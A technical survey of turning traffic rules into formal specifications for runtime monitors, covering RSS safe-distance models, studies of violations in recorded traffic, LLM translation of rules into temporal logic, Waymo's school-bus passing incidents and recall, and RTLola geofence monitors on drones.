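The fourth row could describe a wet road. The last row uses separate braking limits for the two cars, as *SanDRA* (2025) does in its version of the German rule. With separate limits, comparing stopping points is no longer enough. If the rear car can brake harder than the front one, the two may touch while braking even though their stopping points are apart. Rizaldi and colleagues therefore formally proved their definition of the safe distance and built checkers that they also proved correct.

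Then there is the car that cuts in. Suppose a car is following at a comfortable 60 metres when another driver moves into the gap, 20 metres ahead. Under the formula above, the car behind is immediately in violation, although its own driving hasn't changed. A formaliser can repair this with a grace period:

*always (a vehicle is ahead, and none has cut in during the last 3 seconds → the gap is safe)*

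But the statute doesn't specify the 3 seconds either, and during that time the monitor ignores a gap that may be dangerously short. Someone must also decide whether a cut-in begins when the other car starts to move sideways or when it crosses the line.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Engineers at Mobileye, a company that develops driving technology, proposed to settle these choices by stating openly what a careful driver may assume about everyone else. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It formalises an interpretation of the duty of care, the principle in tort law that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The model starts from five common-sense rules:

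1. Never run into the back of another vehicle.
2. Leave enough room when moving in front of someone.
3. Don't force a way through, even with priority.
4. Take extra care wherever something blocks the view.
5. Prevent a crash whenever this is possible without causing a different one.

For the first rule, RSS uses a more pessimistic safe distance than the one above. It assumes that the front car brakes as hard as a_max,brake. Meanwhile the rear car accelerates at a_max,accel throughout its response time ρ, and then brakes at only a_min,brake:

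*safe distance = v_rear × ρ + ½ a_max,accel × ρ² + (v_rear + ρ × a_max,accel)²/(2 a_min,brake) − v_front²/(2 a_max,brake)*

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. When the gap falls below the safe distance, the situation is dangerous and the rear car must make a "proper response". After the response time, it must brake at a_min,brake or harder until the gap is safe again, and if it stops, it must not set off while the danger lasts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always responds this way never hits the car ahead, provided that the front car doesn't brake harder than a_max,brake or drive backwards. The gap was safe just before each dangerous episode began, so by definition it was large enough for the response to work.

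The proof holds for any parameter values, but the resulting driving varies greatly. *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses values from earlier studies: a response time of just under half a second, braking of about 2.1 m/s² for the rear car and up to 7.6 m/s² for the front car. For the two cars in the example, these give a safe distance of about 198 metres, four times the earlier result. If a_max,brake were infinite, the rear car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and traffic could not flow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the values, because the values determine what drivers may assume about one another.

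RSS suits monitoring because it separates what engineers can prove from what they have to observe. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) explains that engineers can prove no collision occurs if all vehicles follow the rules, but must assume that the vehicles do follow them. Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019) wrote the RSS assumptions in STL so that existing tools could test and monitor them. After a crash, such a monitor could report whether the rear car braked in time and whether the front car braked harder than the model allows. These findings bear directly on who was responsible, but they settle the question only if the court accepts the model's parameters.

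### The formulas on recorded traffic

Running a formalised traffic rule on recordings of human drivers tests whether the formula captures the rule as much as whether the drivers obey it. Esterle and colleagues used recordings of two merging areas, one in Germany and one on a Chinese highway. Yu and colleagues monitored every vehicle in two larger Chinese collections, one from congested highways (about 54,000 vehicle tracks) and one from four city intersections (about 31,000 tracks, including pedestrians and cyclists).

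| Study | Rule | Traffic | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esterle and colleagues | Safe distance to the vehicle ahead | German merge | about 8% of the time |
| Esterle and colleagues | Safe distance to the vehicle ahead | Chinese merge | about 4% of the time |
| Esterle and colleagues | Safe distance to the vehicle behind when changing lanes | both | about 1 in 4 lane changes |
| Yu and colleagues | Speed within the legal range | Chinese highways | 18,017 of 18,953 (95%) |
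| Yu and colleagues | At least 50 m to the vehicle ahead | Chinese highways | 15,423 of 18,261 (84%) |
| Yu and colleagues | Enough room for the vehicle behind when changing lanes | Chinese highways | 704 of 3,729 (19%) |
| Yu and colleagues | No running of red lights | Chinese intersections | 545 of 12,994 (4%) |
| Yu and colleagues | Left-turning vehicles do not interfere with oncoming traffic | Chinese intersections | 101 of 5,467 (2%) |

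The percentages depend heavily on how the researchers count. Esterle and colleagues found many more violations of the safe distance than Rizaldi and colleagues had, and they attribute the difference to including a reaction time. Their lane-change percentage would fall almost to zero if they divided by the whole recording, because that rule applies only at the moment a car crosses the line.

Esterle and colleagues also suggest that a violation rate close to 100% probably means there is an error in the formalisation. By that standard, the top two rates in Yu and colleagues' study look suspicious. The monitor applied the law as written, including a minimum speed of 100 km/h in the left lane of a two-lane carriageway, but the roads were too congested for most drivers to comply. One car, travelling at 55.5 km/h and 19.7 metres behind the next, broke both the speed rule and the 50-metre rule. Yet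 if the car ahead was moving at the same speed, the safe-distance formula with equal braking and a 1-second reaction requires only 15.4 metres, so an alarm would have been legally correct but of little use to the car.

For the vague articles, Yu and colleagues derived thresholds from the recordings. They assumed that a legal manoeuvre causes no crash and forces no other vehicle to change its behaviour. They counted a following vehicle as disturbed if it braked at more than 0.7 m/s², a figure from a UN braking regulation, or swerved outside the range in which drivers normally drift. The resulting minimum distance to the car behind grows with the speed difference. A driver changing lanes while travelling 5 m/s slower than the car behind must leave about 31 metres. They limited driving on a lane line to 6 seconds because 99% of lane changes took less time.

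The method produces limits that most drivers already respect, which makes a penalty easier to defend. But it turns common practice into the legal standard, whether or not the practice is safe. Disturbed and undisturbed drivers also overlap too much for any threshold to separate them cleanly. The chosen lane-change threshold wrongly flagged 160 compliant manoeuvres and missed 8 non-compliant ones, although Yu and colleagues wanted few false alarms. They then installed the monitor in a self-driving truck and staged three violations on a test road. It detected all three, and the computation took about 1.3 milliseconds. In one test, the truck closed in on a slower vehicle and the monitor reported a violation when the gap reached 50 metres. These tests show that the software works in a real vehicle, but three staged scenarios can't validate the thresholds.

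Observed behaviour doesn't always show which rule applies. *No driver, No Regulation?* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, gives the example of a car moving into the right-hand lane, which may be changing lanes or starting to overtake illegally on the right. A monitor with access to the car's planned path could distinguish the two immediately. The 2024 version uses only observed behaviour, so that regulators have an independent record.

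Highways are also the simpler setting. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff cite figures showing that keeping too little distance caused 16.1% of accidents and inappropriate speed 10.8%, while other major categories occur mainly at intersections. A car can fix the first two problems by slowing down, but at an intersection it has to obey many rules at once. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) reports that Maierhofer's group first translated interstate rules from German law and the Vienna Convention, including those on safe distance and overtaking, into temporal logic, and then extended the approach to right of way and traffic lights in MTL.

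Testers can also use formalised laws to find faults in driving software before it reaches the road. *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) specified 24 Chinese traffic laws in a language based on STL and searched in simulation for situations in which Apollo, Baidu's driving software, broke them. Apollo violated 14 of the 24 laws, and 173 of the generated test cases ended in accidents.

### What resists formalisation

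Vague legal wording can be formalised in very different ways. Section 3(1) of the StVO prohibits drivers from going too fast to keep constant control of the vehicle. Esterle and colleagues take this to mean that a driver loses control when the tyres can't deliver the forces that the manoeuvre needs. In *TR2MTL*, Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) replaced the phrase with "speed less than the maximum speed limit". A car doing 100 km/h on ice where the limit is 120 km/h would violate the first version but satisfy the second.

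Translating a law into a specification can also turn a permission into a duty. Article 38 of the Chinese regulations permits vehicles that have already crossed the stop line to continue when the light turns yellow. In Sun and colleagues' specification, a car at the line must be moving within two time steps. Yu and colleagues also formalised the article, but they check only whether the car reached the line before the light changed. A car that hesitates at the line on yellow therefore violates Sun and colleagues' specification but satisfies Yu and colleagues'.

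Exceptions make formulas longer and add vague terms. German law forbids overtaking on the right, but Esterle and colleagues found exceptions for lanes that branch off, acceleration lanes, dense traffic, and built-up areas other than motorways. Each exception becomes a negated condition in the formula's premise. The law gives no figure for dense traffic, so they defined it as at least eight other vehicles within 20 metres.

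Some rules contradict each other. Where a lane ends, the StVO requires drivers to let vehicles merge in turn. On motorways it also gives traffic on the main carriageway the right of way, and it doesn't state which rule takes precedence. Esterle and colleagues note that courts often split the blame after accidents in such merges. Similarly, in many countries a red light means stop, but a green arrow beside it allows a turn. Alves and Schwammberger (2022), in *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification*, propose searching for such conflicts automatically by running formal models of the rules together. They add that a car needs a plan for a defective traffic light or a sign covered in graffiti, or it might wait forever.

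Even a clean formula may apply in only one country. Yu and colleagues think that national laws differ mainly in their thresholds, which would let engineers reuse the same formulas with new numbers. That seems too optimistic for following distance, because China sets a fixed minimum in metres while Germany bases its standard on stopping. Rule 170 of the UK Highway Code tells drivers to wait for a "safe gap" before entering a junction. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (Schwammberger and Alves, 2021) extends a spatial logic to express this rule, because LTL describes only the order of events. Later work by Schwammberger and Alves does not specify the size of the gap, since it depends on the road surface, the weather and the brakes.

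Henry Prakken, who studies AI and law, examined these difficulties together in a 2017 case study of Dutch traffic law. He found exceptions, conflicting rules, vague terms, changes in the law and a need for common sense, all of which had long troubled attempts to model legal reasoning on computers. Lawyers handle these problems by weighing arguments and comparing cases, and they can recognise an exception that nobody wrote down. A monitor with a fixed formula can't do this, even if someone supplies the numbers the law leaves out. If a driver crosses a solid line to avoid a child, a court may excuse it, but the monitor reports a violation unless someone foresaw the case.

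Some researchers have instead used deontic logic, which has operators for obligation and permission, and "defeasible" versions in which a more specific rule can override a general one. This works well for a green arrow, but only because the rulebook already contains that exception.

Another approach is to rank the rules. Censi and colleagues' "rulebooks", which Manas and colleagues describe in their survey, order rules by importance, so that avoiding a collision ranks above staying in the lane. Xiao and colleagues went further and sorted all rules into strictly ordered classes, so any two rules can be compared. A planner can then choose the path that breaks only the least important rules. With ranked rules, a monitor has to check whether the car broke a rule without needing to, rather than just whether it broke one. That is closer to what a court would ask, but answering it requires knowing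 what else the car could have done, which a trace doesn't record.

Alves and Schwammberger doubt that any single ranking of the rules can work, because priorities depend on the situation. Their objection is strongest for rules of similar weight, such as keeping right and letting others merge. But few people would dispute that avoiding a pedestrian comes before respecting a lane marking, and a ranking that covered only such clear cases would remove many pointless alarms.

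### Can language models do the translation?

Formalising a traffic code by hand is slow. Yu and colleagues split the 25 articles on driving a motor vehicle in one chapter of Chinese regulations into 93 provisions. Language models could speed this up, and Manas and colleagues tested how well the models translate 50 traffic rules, mostly from the StVO and the Vienna Convention, into MTL.

Each model received two worked examples, a template of allowed operators and a list of predicates. GPT-4 translated 72.9% of the rules correctly when the examples included step-by-step reasoning, and 43.8% when they contained only the rule and the finished formula. The weakest model, Bloomz, translated 22.9% and 10.4% correctly. All of GPT-4's formulas with reasoning were grammatically valid. Most of its errors were wrong logical connectives, followed by wrong predicates. With either error, a monitor runs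 normally but checks the wrong rule. One test rule applied "at roundabouts and crossroads". Its formula needs "or", because a car cannot be at both at once, and only the GPT models used it.

The GPT-4 version in the test dates from March 2023, so the score is weak evidence of what current models can do. A more important limitation is that, before the test, the researchers had replaced vague phrases with concrete ones, including in the "constant control" rule, and had merged provisions that refer to each other. The models therefore translated rules whose hardest legal questions people had already answered. Better models will make fewer errors with "and" and "or", but they can't translate a reaction time that the statute doesn't contain.

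Later work gives language models other tasks. In a system by Cai and colleagues, described in the 2025 survey, software retrieves the traffic laws that apply to the current scene, and a language model interprets them for the car's planner, with an explanation in plain words. *SanDRA* uses a language model to make driving decisions and checks that they are safe with a formal analysis of where the car could go. The check includes formalised traffic rules, such as the German safe distance. An error by the language model is less dangerous here because the rules don't come from the model.

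### What regulators require

The UN regulation of June 2026 leaves monitoring and reporting to manufacturers, while California also acts on individual offences. From July 2026, Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 law, allows police officers to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Passing a stopped school bus, as Waymo's robotaxis have done, is one such offence. The manufacturer must submit the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which grants permits for driverless cars.

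A Californian notice depends on an officer seeing something and judging it to be an offence. An onboard monitor would also record offences that nobody saw, but it needs thresholds set in advance. If a regulator demanded a report for every breach of the 50-metre rule, most cars on the congested highways in Yu and colleagues' data would have triggered one. Yu and colleagues want government agencies and other interested parties to agree on the final thresholds before cars use them widely.

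## Why did robotaxis drive past stopped school buses?

The law on school buses looks much easier to formalise than the rule on following distance, because no one has to estimate a reaction time. When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. In Texas, drivers who approach it must stop and stay stopped while the signals are on. Yet since September 2025, school districts in Austin and Atlanta have recorded about 30 cases of Waymo's driverless taxis passing such a bus. The official documents describe one failure in which the software put another rule first and another in which a person gave the car a wrong answer.

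### The August release and the recall

Waymo traced the problem to a version of its driving software that it released on 20 August 2025 and deployed widely in mid-September. It reported this in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The cars were already designed not to impede priority vehicles, which for Waymo include public buses and school buses. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on to clear the path while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

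In the notation used for traffic law, the car had two rules:

*always (a school bus has stopped with its signals on → do not pass it)*

*always (the car is impeding a priority vehicle → move out of the way)*

Each rule is sensible by itself, but like the German rules on merging, they conflict when both premises are true. The new predictions made the second premise true at stopped school buses, and the software gave that rule precedence. The prediction was also odd. As the safety engineer Phil Koopman points out, a bus that is loading children won't pull away until the driver has closed the door and turned off the signals (Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*), so a waiting car has no reason to move.

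In the first known event, on 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then proceeded before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo found this event through its own field monitoring, and the police issued no citation. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car with no safety operator on board came out of a side street beside a stopped bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near children who were getting off, and continued along the other side past the stop arm. A media report of this incident led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, described in NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The two accounts may concern the same event, although the car slowed in the first and stopped in the second. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

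In October, Waymo's engineers found the cause of a rise in such events. On 30 October, a company committee decided to send out a fix ahead of the normal release schedule, and the cars received it between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritised getting out of the way over staying stopped for a bus with its signals on.

On 20 November, lawyers for the Austin school district wrote to Waymo that they had now counted 19 violations since the start of the school year (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code*, 2025). Five came after Waymo told the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one of the five, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road when it drove past the bus. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating during the hours when children travel to and from school,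 but Waymo declined.

The rollout lasted until 17 November, so some of those five cars may still have had the old software. The old software can't explain an incident on 1 December, when a Waymo car passed a bus that had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute, according to the school official quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*.

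On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had a fix and planned to file a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided to file one on 2 December, and the company filed recall 25E084 eight days later. It covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which Waymo owned and had already repaired with an update. Waymo reported 12 related citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

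Waymo's chief safety officer told the US Senate in February 2026 that every software update goes through a review before release, ending with this same safety board (Peña (2026), in *Written Testimony*). If the August release went through that process, the reviewers missed how a change to the predictions would affect a car's behaviour at a school bus. Testing can easily miss an interaction like this, because both features work correctly when engineers test them separately.

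### The wrong answer of 12 January 2026

The best-documented incident happened after the fix and unfolded differently. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, used video to reconstruct it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 in the morning, a school bus stopped on an undivided street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before the agent replied, a fourth vehicle passed the bus in the lane beside the Waymo car. The agent answered "No". The Waymo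 car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, only one of them Waymo's, and there was no crash.

Waymo told Congress in February that its remote staff do not drive the cars and that a car can reject their suggestions (Interaksyon, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026). This car evidently didn't reject the remote agent's answer. The NTSB has not explained why the agent gave the wrong answer, and its preliminary account of March 2026 does not determine the probable cause. The NTSB also mentions there another incident two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route.

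The wording of the question may matter. It combines two statements, "this is a school bus" and "its signals are active", so a "No" doesn't show which one the agent thought was false. Two separate questions would have given the car more to compare with its own sensor data.

### Running both incidents through a stop rule

There is no public evidence that Waymo's cars carried a formal runtime monitor, and neither the company nor the investigators have published the duty to stop as a formula. The following analysis is therefore hypothetical. It asks what a monitor would have reported if it had checked these two rules, which leave out the law's exceptions:

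*No passing: always (a school bus has stopped with its signals on → the car does not draw level with it)*

*No restarting: always (a school bus has stopped with its signals on, and the car has stopped for it → the car does not move)*

A car "draws level" when its distance to the bus was above zero at the previous reading and is now zero or less. The monitor therefore doesn't flag a car that was already beside the bus when the lights came on.

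The second rule gives the earlier alarm. It is violated when the waiting car starts to roll, while braking can still keep it from passing the bus. But a monitor that checked only this duty to "remain stopped" would have missed the first known case, on 22 September. That car slowed to 5 miles per hour, and if it never stopped completely, the premise "the car has stopped for it" was never true and the rule was never violated. The "no passing" rule is violated when the car reaches the bus. Someone also has to choose how far a car may creep forward before it counts as moving under the "no restarting" rule.

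For 12 January, the result depends on where the monitor gets the predicate "its signals are on". One monitor could read the signals correctly from the camera images. Another could accept the remote agent's answer as fact:

| Moment | Actual signals | Verdict with a correct reading | Verdict with the remote answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car stops for the bus | on | unknown | unknown |
| The agent replies "No" | on | unknown | unknown |
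| The car moves off | on | violated ("no restarting") | unknown |
| The car passes the bus | on | violated (both rules) | unknown |

The second monitor never raises an alarm. It correctly evaluates the same formulas as the first monitor, but it relies on a false premise from the moment the agent replies.

The second monitor would probably have caught the September event. Waymo mentioned no remote answer in its description of that failure, and the car was already yielding to the bus, so its perception software had presumably recognised the signals. The error came later, in the decision to move. A monitor that shares a car's perception can catch bad decisions, but it will repeat the car's perception errors. This is one reason engineers try to keep a monitor independent of the system it checks.

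One option Koopman suggests is to treat every stopped school bus as if it were loading, whatever its lights show. The monitor would then need only the predicate "a school bus has stopped ahead". This would have worked on 12 January if the car had relied on its own classification of the vehicle instead of the agent's "No". However, a car might hold up traffic by waiting behind an empty bus parked at the kerb. A less drastic rule would let the car proceed only after its own sensors had detected the signals turning off, and a remote answer would only prompt the car to check again.

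Four drivers had passed the bus that morning before the agent replied. Yu and colleagues derived their thresholds for vague traffic rules from what most drivers do, and on this street that method would have made the violation look normal.

### Who noticed

Most of the public record comes from cameras on the buses. Austin's stop-arm cameras record vehicles that fail to stop while the arm is out. The district collected the recordings, and both the Austin and Atlanta districts reported violations to local police, who cited Waymo, according to Education Week (2026). This arrangement resembles an offline monitor outside the car. A camera on the bus has an advantage over a monitor in the car because it doesn't have to detect from across the street whether the bus's signals are on.

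The public counts therefore depend on where the cameras are. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week it had no documented violations around its buses, but Koopman suspects many more incidents occurred where buses have no enforcement cameras.

Waymo's field monitoring also partly worked. It detected the 22 September event without a citation, and engineers noticed the rising rate in October, but the last car did not receive the fix until eight weeks after that first event. The criteria Waymo's monitoring uses to identify violations are not public. On 3 December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how it checks that its cars obey signals mounted on buses, under what criteria a car or a remote agent may decide to proceed past a stopped bus, and how many times each car had encountered one.

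### Did the fix work?

School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported that Austin's count had reached 24 by mid-January 2026. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its investigation with a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The query will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished the update.

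NHTSA counted more incidents after the fix than before it, but those counts don't show whether the rate fell. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the update was complete, and NHTSA sent its query almost a year after that. If its count covers that whole year, most incidents could have come after the fix even if the fix had halved their frequency. The total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The query is not a finding that the fix failed, but the later incidents show that it didn't end the violations.

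Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has "received no citations since March". This is encouraging but weaker evidence than it looks, because the period includes the summer holidays and a citation requires someone to record and report the violation. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that when Waymo announced the recall, it said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. Waymo cited a record of 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, but that figure covers all of its driving and doesn't measure how often the cars obey one particular rule.

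Human drivers break this rule too, and they account for the vast majority of the thousands of violations recorded in Austin, School Bus Fleet reports. Koopman argues that the robotaxis still compare badly. Their 24 violations from a local fleet of about 200 cars work out to 12 for every 100 cars, while he puts the human figure at roughly 1%. This comparison is rough because a robotaxi is on the road for much more of the day than a private car and meets more buses. A fair one would divide violations by encounters with stopped buses, which is why NHTSA's request for that number matters. Koopman's comparison of repeat violations is more convincing. About 98% of the drivers whom Austin penalised in the first semester did not receive a second penalty, whereas Waymo's cars kept passing stopped buses after an update meant to prevent it.

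Koopman also doubts the official cause. In many of the videos, he writes, the car did not visibly stop or slow down, so it can't have been waiting and then moved because it was in the way. If he is right, there was at least one more fault, perhaps in recognising the signals, and a fix that only reordered two rules would not have corrected it. Waymo's update also changed other behaviour around school buses, but the recall report doesn't specify how. Koopman proposes removing stopped school buses from the cars' operational design domain until Waymo can prove that the problem is solved. The cars would then have to avoid bus routes at school times, or shut down safely if they met a bus.

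## What do monitors check on drones, and how well do they work?

There is public evidence of how formal monitors perform on drones, but not on Waymo's cars. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and Saarland University have published the rules their monitors check, flown some of the monitors, and reported mistakes they found in the rules.

### From single sensors to the whole operation

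Aviation standards divide an aircraft into items (single units such as a sensor), systems (items that work together) and the aircraft as a whole. Schirmer adds two levels above these, the mission and the operation, because an autonomous drone can be in perfect working order and still be somewhere it shouldn't. Most of the examples below are Schirmer's:

| Level | What the monitor examines | Example property |
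|---|---|---|
| Item | A single unit | The lidar, a laser distance sensor, delivers at least one valid measurement every second |
| System | Several related items | Acceleration readings over one second add up to the measured change in velocity |
| Aircraft | Several systems together | After a command to climb, the altimeter shows a climb within one second |
| Mission | Progress on the current task | The drone reaches waypoint A, then B, then G |
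| Operation | Limits on every mission | The drone stays inside its geofence, the virtual boundary of the area where it may fly |

The levels depend on one another, since a GPS fault at the item level can cause a false alarm at the operation level or hide a real breach there. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA have used the same hierarchy in flight tests on a high-altitude research aircraft.

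### Rules written as streams

Temporal logic can easily express that A happens before B, but it is harder to use for a rule such as "the average altitude over one second changes by at most 5 metres from one second to the next". An STL predicate uses the readings of a single moment, so other code would have to supply the average. The DLR projects therefore use the stream-based language RTLola. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) explains RTLola with the example of a drone that watches for other aircraft.

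An RTLola specification has three parts. Input streams carry the raw data, such as GPS positions. Output streams are equations that the monitor recalculates as data arrive, and they can use earlier values or totals over a time window. Triggers are conditions that raise an alarm. One DLR specification checks GPS quality like this:

- **Input:** the number of satellites in range.
- **Output:** 1 if that number is below nine, otherwise 0.
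- **Trigger:** once a second, warn if the outputs of the last 5 seconds add up to more than 12.

A brief loss of satellites doesn't set off this alarm, but a persistent shortage does.

Before the flight, software analyses which streams depend on which others. It works out a valid order of calculation and rejects circular definitions such as "a equals not a". It also determines how many old values each stream has to keep, so engineers know the monitor's memory use before take-off. Fixing memory use in advance limits which statistics a monitor can calculate in flight. It can calculate a two-minute average from the sums and counts of shorter slices, but an exact median requires all the readings, and their number may be unknown in advance.

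Schirmer compares RTLola with ordinary code on the rule that a drone's altitude must rise over three consecutive readings within a second of a command to climb. The RTLola version takes three lines and the hand-written one about forty, including a separate timer. The hand-written version also overwrites its record of the climb at every reading, so it raises a false alarm if the drone climbs promptly and levels off before that second is over.

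### A geofence monitor, step by step

Suppose a drone flies north towards a straight fence 500 metres from its starting point, and the monitor receives one position per second. In simplified notation, the specification could be:

```
input   y                               (metres north of the start)
output  distance  := 500 - y
output  speed     := previous distance - distance
output  time_left := distance / speed   (only while speed > 0)
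trigger distance < 0                    "Fence crossed"
trigger time_left < 5                   "Fence ahead"
```

The first reading has no previous distance, so the engineer must supply a default value. Using the current distance makes the initial speed zero, which is harmless here. On a drone flying at 15 metres per second, the streams develop as follows:

| Time | y (m) | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Time left (s) | Alarm |
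|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 410 | 90 | 0 | – | none |
| 1 s | 425 | 75 | 15 | 5 | none |
| 2 s | 440 | 60 | 15 | 4 | "Fence ahead" |

Whether 4 seconds is enough depends on how the flight ends. If the drone reacts after half a second and then brakes at 3 m/s², it covers 7.5 metres before braking and 37.5 metres while braking, and stops 15 metres short of the fence. Stopping takes 5.5 seconds, but the 4-second figure assumes that the drone keeps its speed, so for braking, engineers should compare the stopping distance with the distance to the fence.

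The comparison gives a different result for a parachute, because the drone keeps drifting after the parachute opens. If the parachute takes 2 seconds to open, it opens with 2 seconds to spare, while the drone is still 30 metres inside the fence. But if the drone then sinks for 20 seconds in a tailwind of 6 m/s, it drifts 120 metres and lands 90 metres outside, so the alarm came far too late.

Real fences are polygons, and drones approach them at all angles. Schirmer's monitor draws a line from the previous position to the current one and tests it against every side of the fence:

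1. It calculates where the drone's line and the side would meet if both were extended.
2. It checks that the drone flew towards that point.
3. It checks that the drone flew far enough to reach it.
4. It checks that the point is on the side itself and not on its extension.

If a drone moves from 300 metres east and 490 north to 310 east and 510 north, the line through those points meets the northern fence at 305 east. That crossing point is 11.2 metres from the start and the drone flew 22.4 metres, so it crossed the fence. This method also catches a drone that cuts across a corner of the fence between two position fixes, which a monitor that only checks whether each fix is inside would miss.

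The monitor can test all the sides at the same time, which suits hardware with many parallel circuits. Altitude needs only a separate upper limit. Schirmer found that handling special cases, such as vertical lines, which have no slope, makes the specification much longer and harder to read.

Dividing the distance to the crossing point by the drone's speed gives an estimate of the time left, assuming the drone flies straight. Allowing for turns and gusts, and estimating how often the forecast will be wrong, requires other methods.

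### Why European rules create a need for containment

EU Regulation 2019/947 divides drone flights into three categories. The "open" category covers low-risk flights, such as those of hobbyists. The "specific" category covers flights of intermediate risk, such as infrastructure inspections. The "certified" category covers high-risk flights, such as those carrying passengers, under rules similar to those for manned aviation. Operators in the "specific" category must show in a risk assessment that the planned operation is safe, but they don't have to build the drone to airliner standards. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed an assessment for this purpose called SORA.

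A SORA safety argument can depend largely on where the drone flies. A drone that crashes in an empty field probably harms nobody, so its operator may be able to justify a less reliable aircraft, provided it stays over the field. SORA therefore includes technical requirements for containment. A geofence monitor can help to meet them by checking that the drone stays inside its permitted area, which the rest of the safety argument assumes.

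SORA divides the airspace into nested zones. The drone normally flies in the "flight geography". If it leaves this zone, it enters the "contingency volume" and has to start a contingency procedure, such as turning back. If it leaves that too, an emergency procedure begins, such as ending the flight. The drone then has to come down inside the ground risk buffer, which surrounds both zones.

Schirmer used simulations to test whether such a buffer was wide enough, because deliberately ending real flights is expensive. The study was part of ALAADy, a DLR project on unmanned aircraft for cargo of up to a tonne. It compared a gyrocopter, which cuts its engine and descends on a freely turning rotor, with two fixed-wing aircraft that open a parachute. The simulated aircraft reached the fence at altitudes of 60, 100 or 140 metres, flying straight or turning, with tailwinds of up to 12.4 m/s.

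The parachute aircraft always came down within their 400-metre buffer. The gyrocopter overshot its 1,200-metre buffer in some runs with strong wind. The overshoot was worse when it flew straight at the fence with the wind behind it, because it took longer to settle into its downward spiral. The monitor ended those flights at the fence, as planned, but the designers had underestimated how far the wind would carry the aircraft. The simulator was not a qualified tool, so engineers would have to check these distances by hand before relying on them.

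A wider buffer leaves less space to fly in. FencyCreator, a tool that Schirmer developed, turns a map of the area and the chosen buffers into an RTLola specification, and checks whether the remaining area is usable. In one example, enlarging a buffer from 170 to 250 metres cut a narrow flight area into pieces, leaving no route from start to destination. The operator then has to accept a smaller buffer with stricter wind limits, or fly somewhere else.

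In the United States, operators have needed waivers or exemptions to fly beyond the pilot's visual range. The FAA proposed a general rule for such flights, Part 108, in August 2025.

### From recorded flights to real ones

In early work at DLR, described in *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS*, Adolf, Faymonville and colleagues spent about a year writing specifications for the centre's research drones. They tested the specifications first on flight logs and then on a flight computer on a test rig. The language they started with, a forerunner of RTLola, had no floating-point arithmetic or trigonometric functions, so they had to add both.

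In *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020), Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues built a monitor for superARTIS, a large unmanned helicopter. They put it on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. The monitor shared no processor time or memory with the flight controller, so it couldn't slow the controller down. It got its data from the aircraft's logger, which already collected the position sensors' readings at up to 100 per second. The monitor's three specifications covered the geofence, the plausibility of the GPS data, and the agreement between GPS and the motion sensors. Each needed at most 600 bytes of memory and about 2.1 watts at peak, roughly a third of the power a Raspberry Pi 4 draws.

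The team tested the monitor by replaying old flights with the original timing. On a reconnaissance mission, the recorded path crossed the fence twelve times, and the monitor detected every crossing. Errors in the position estimate may have caused some of the crossings, so the test shows that the monitor's geometric check works, but not that the helicopter actually left the area each time.

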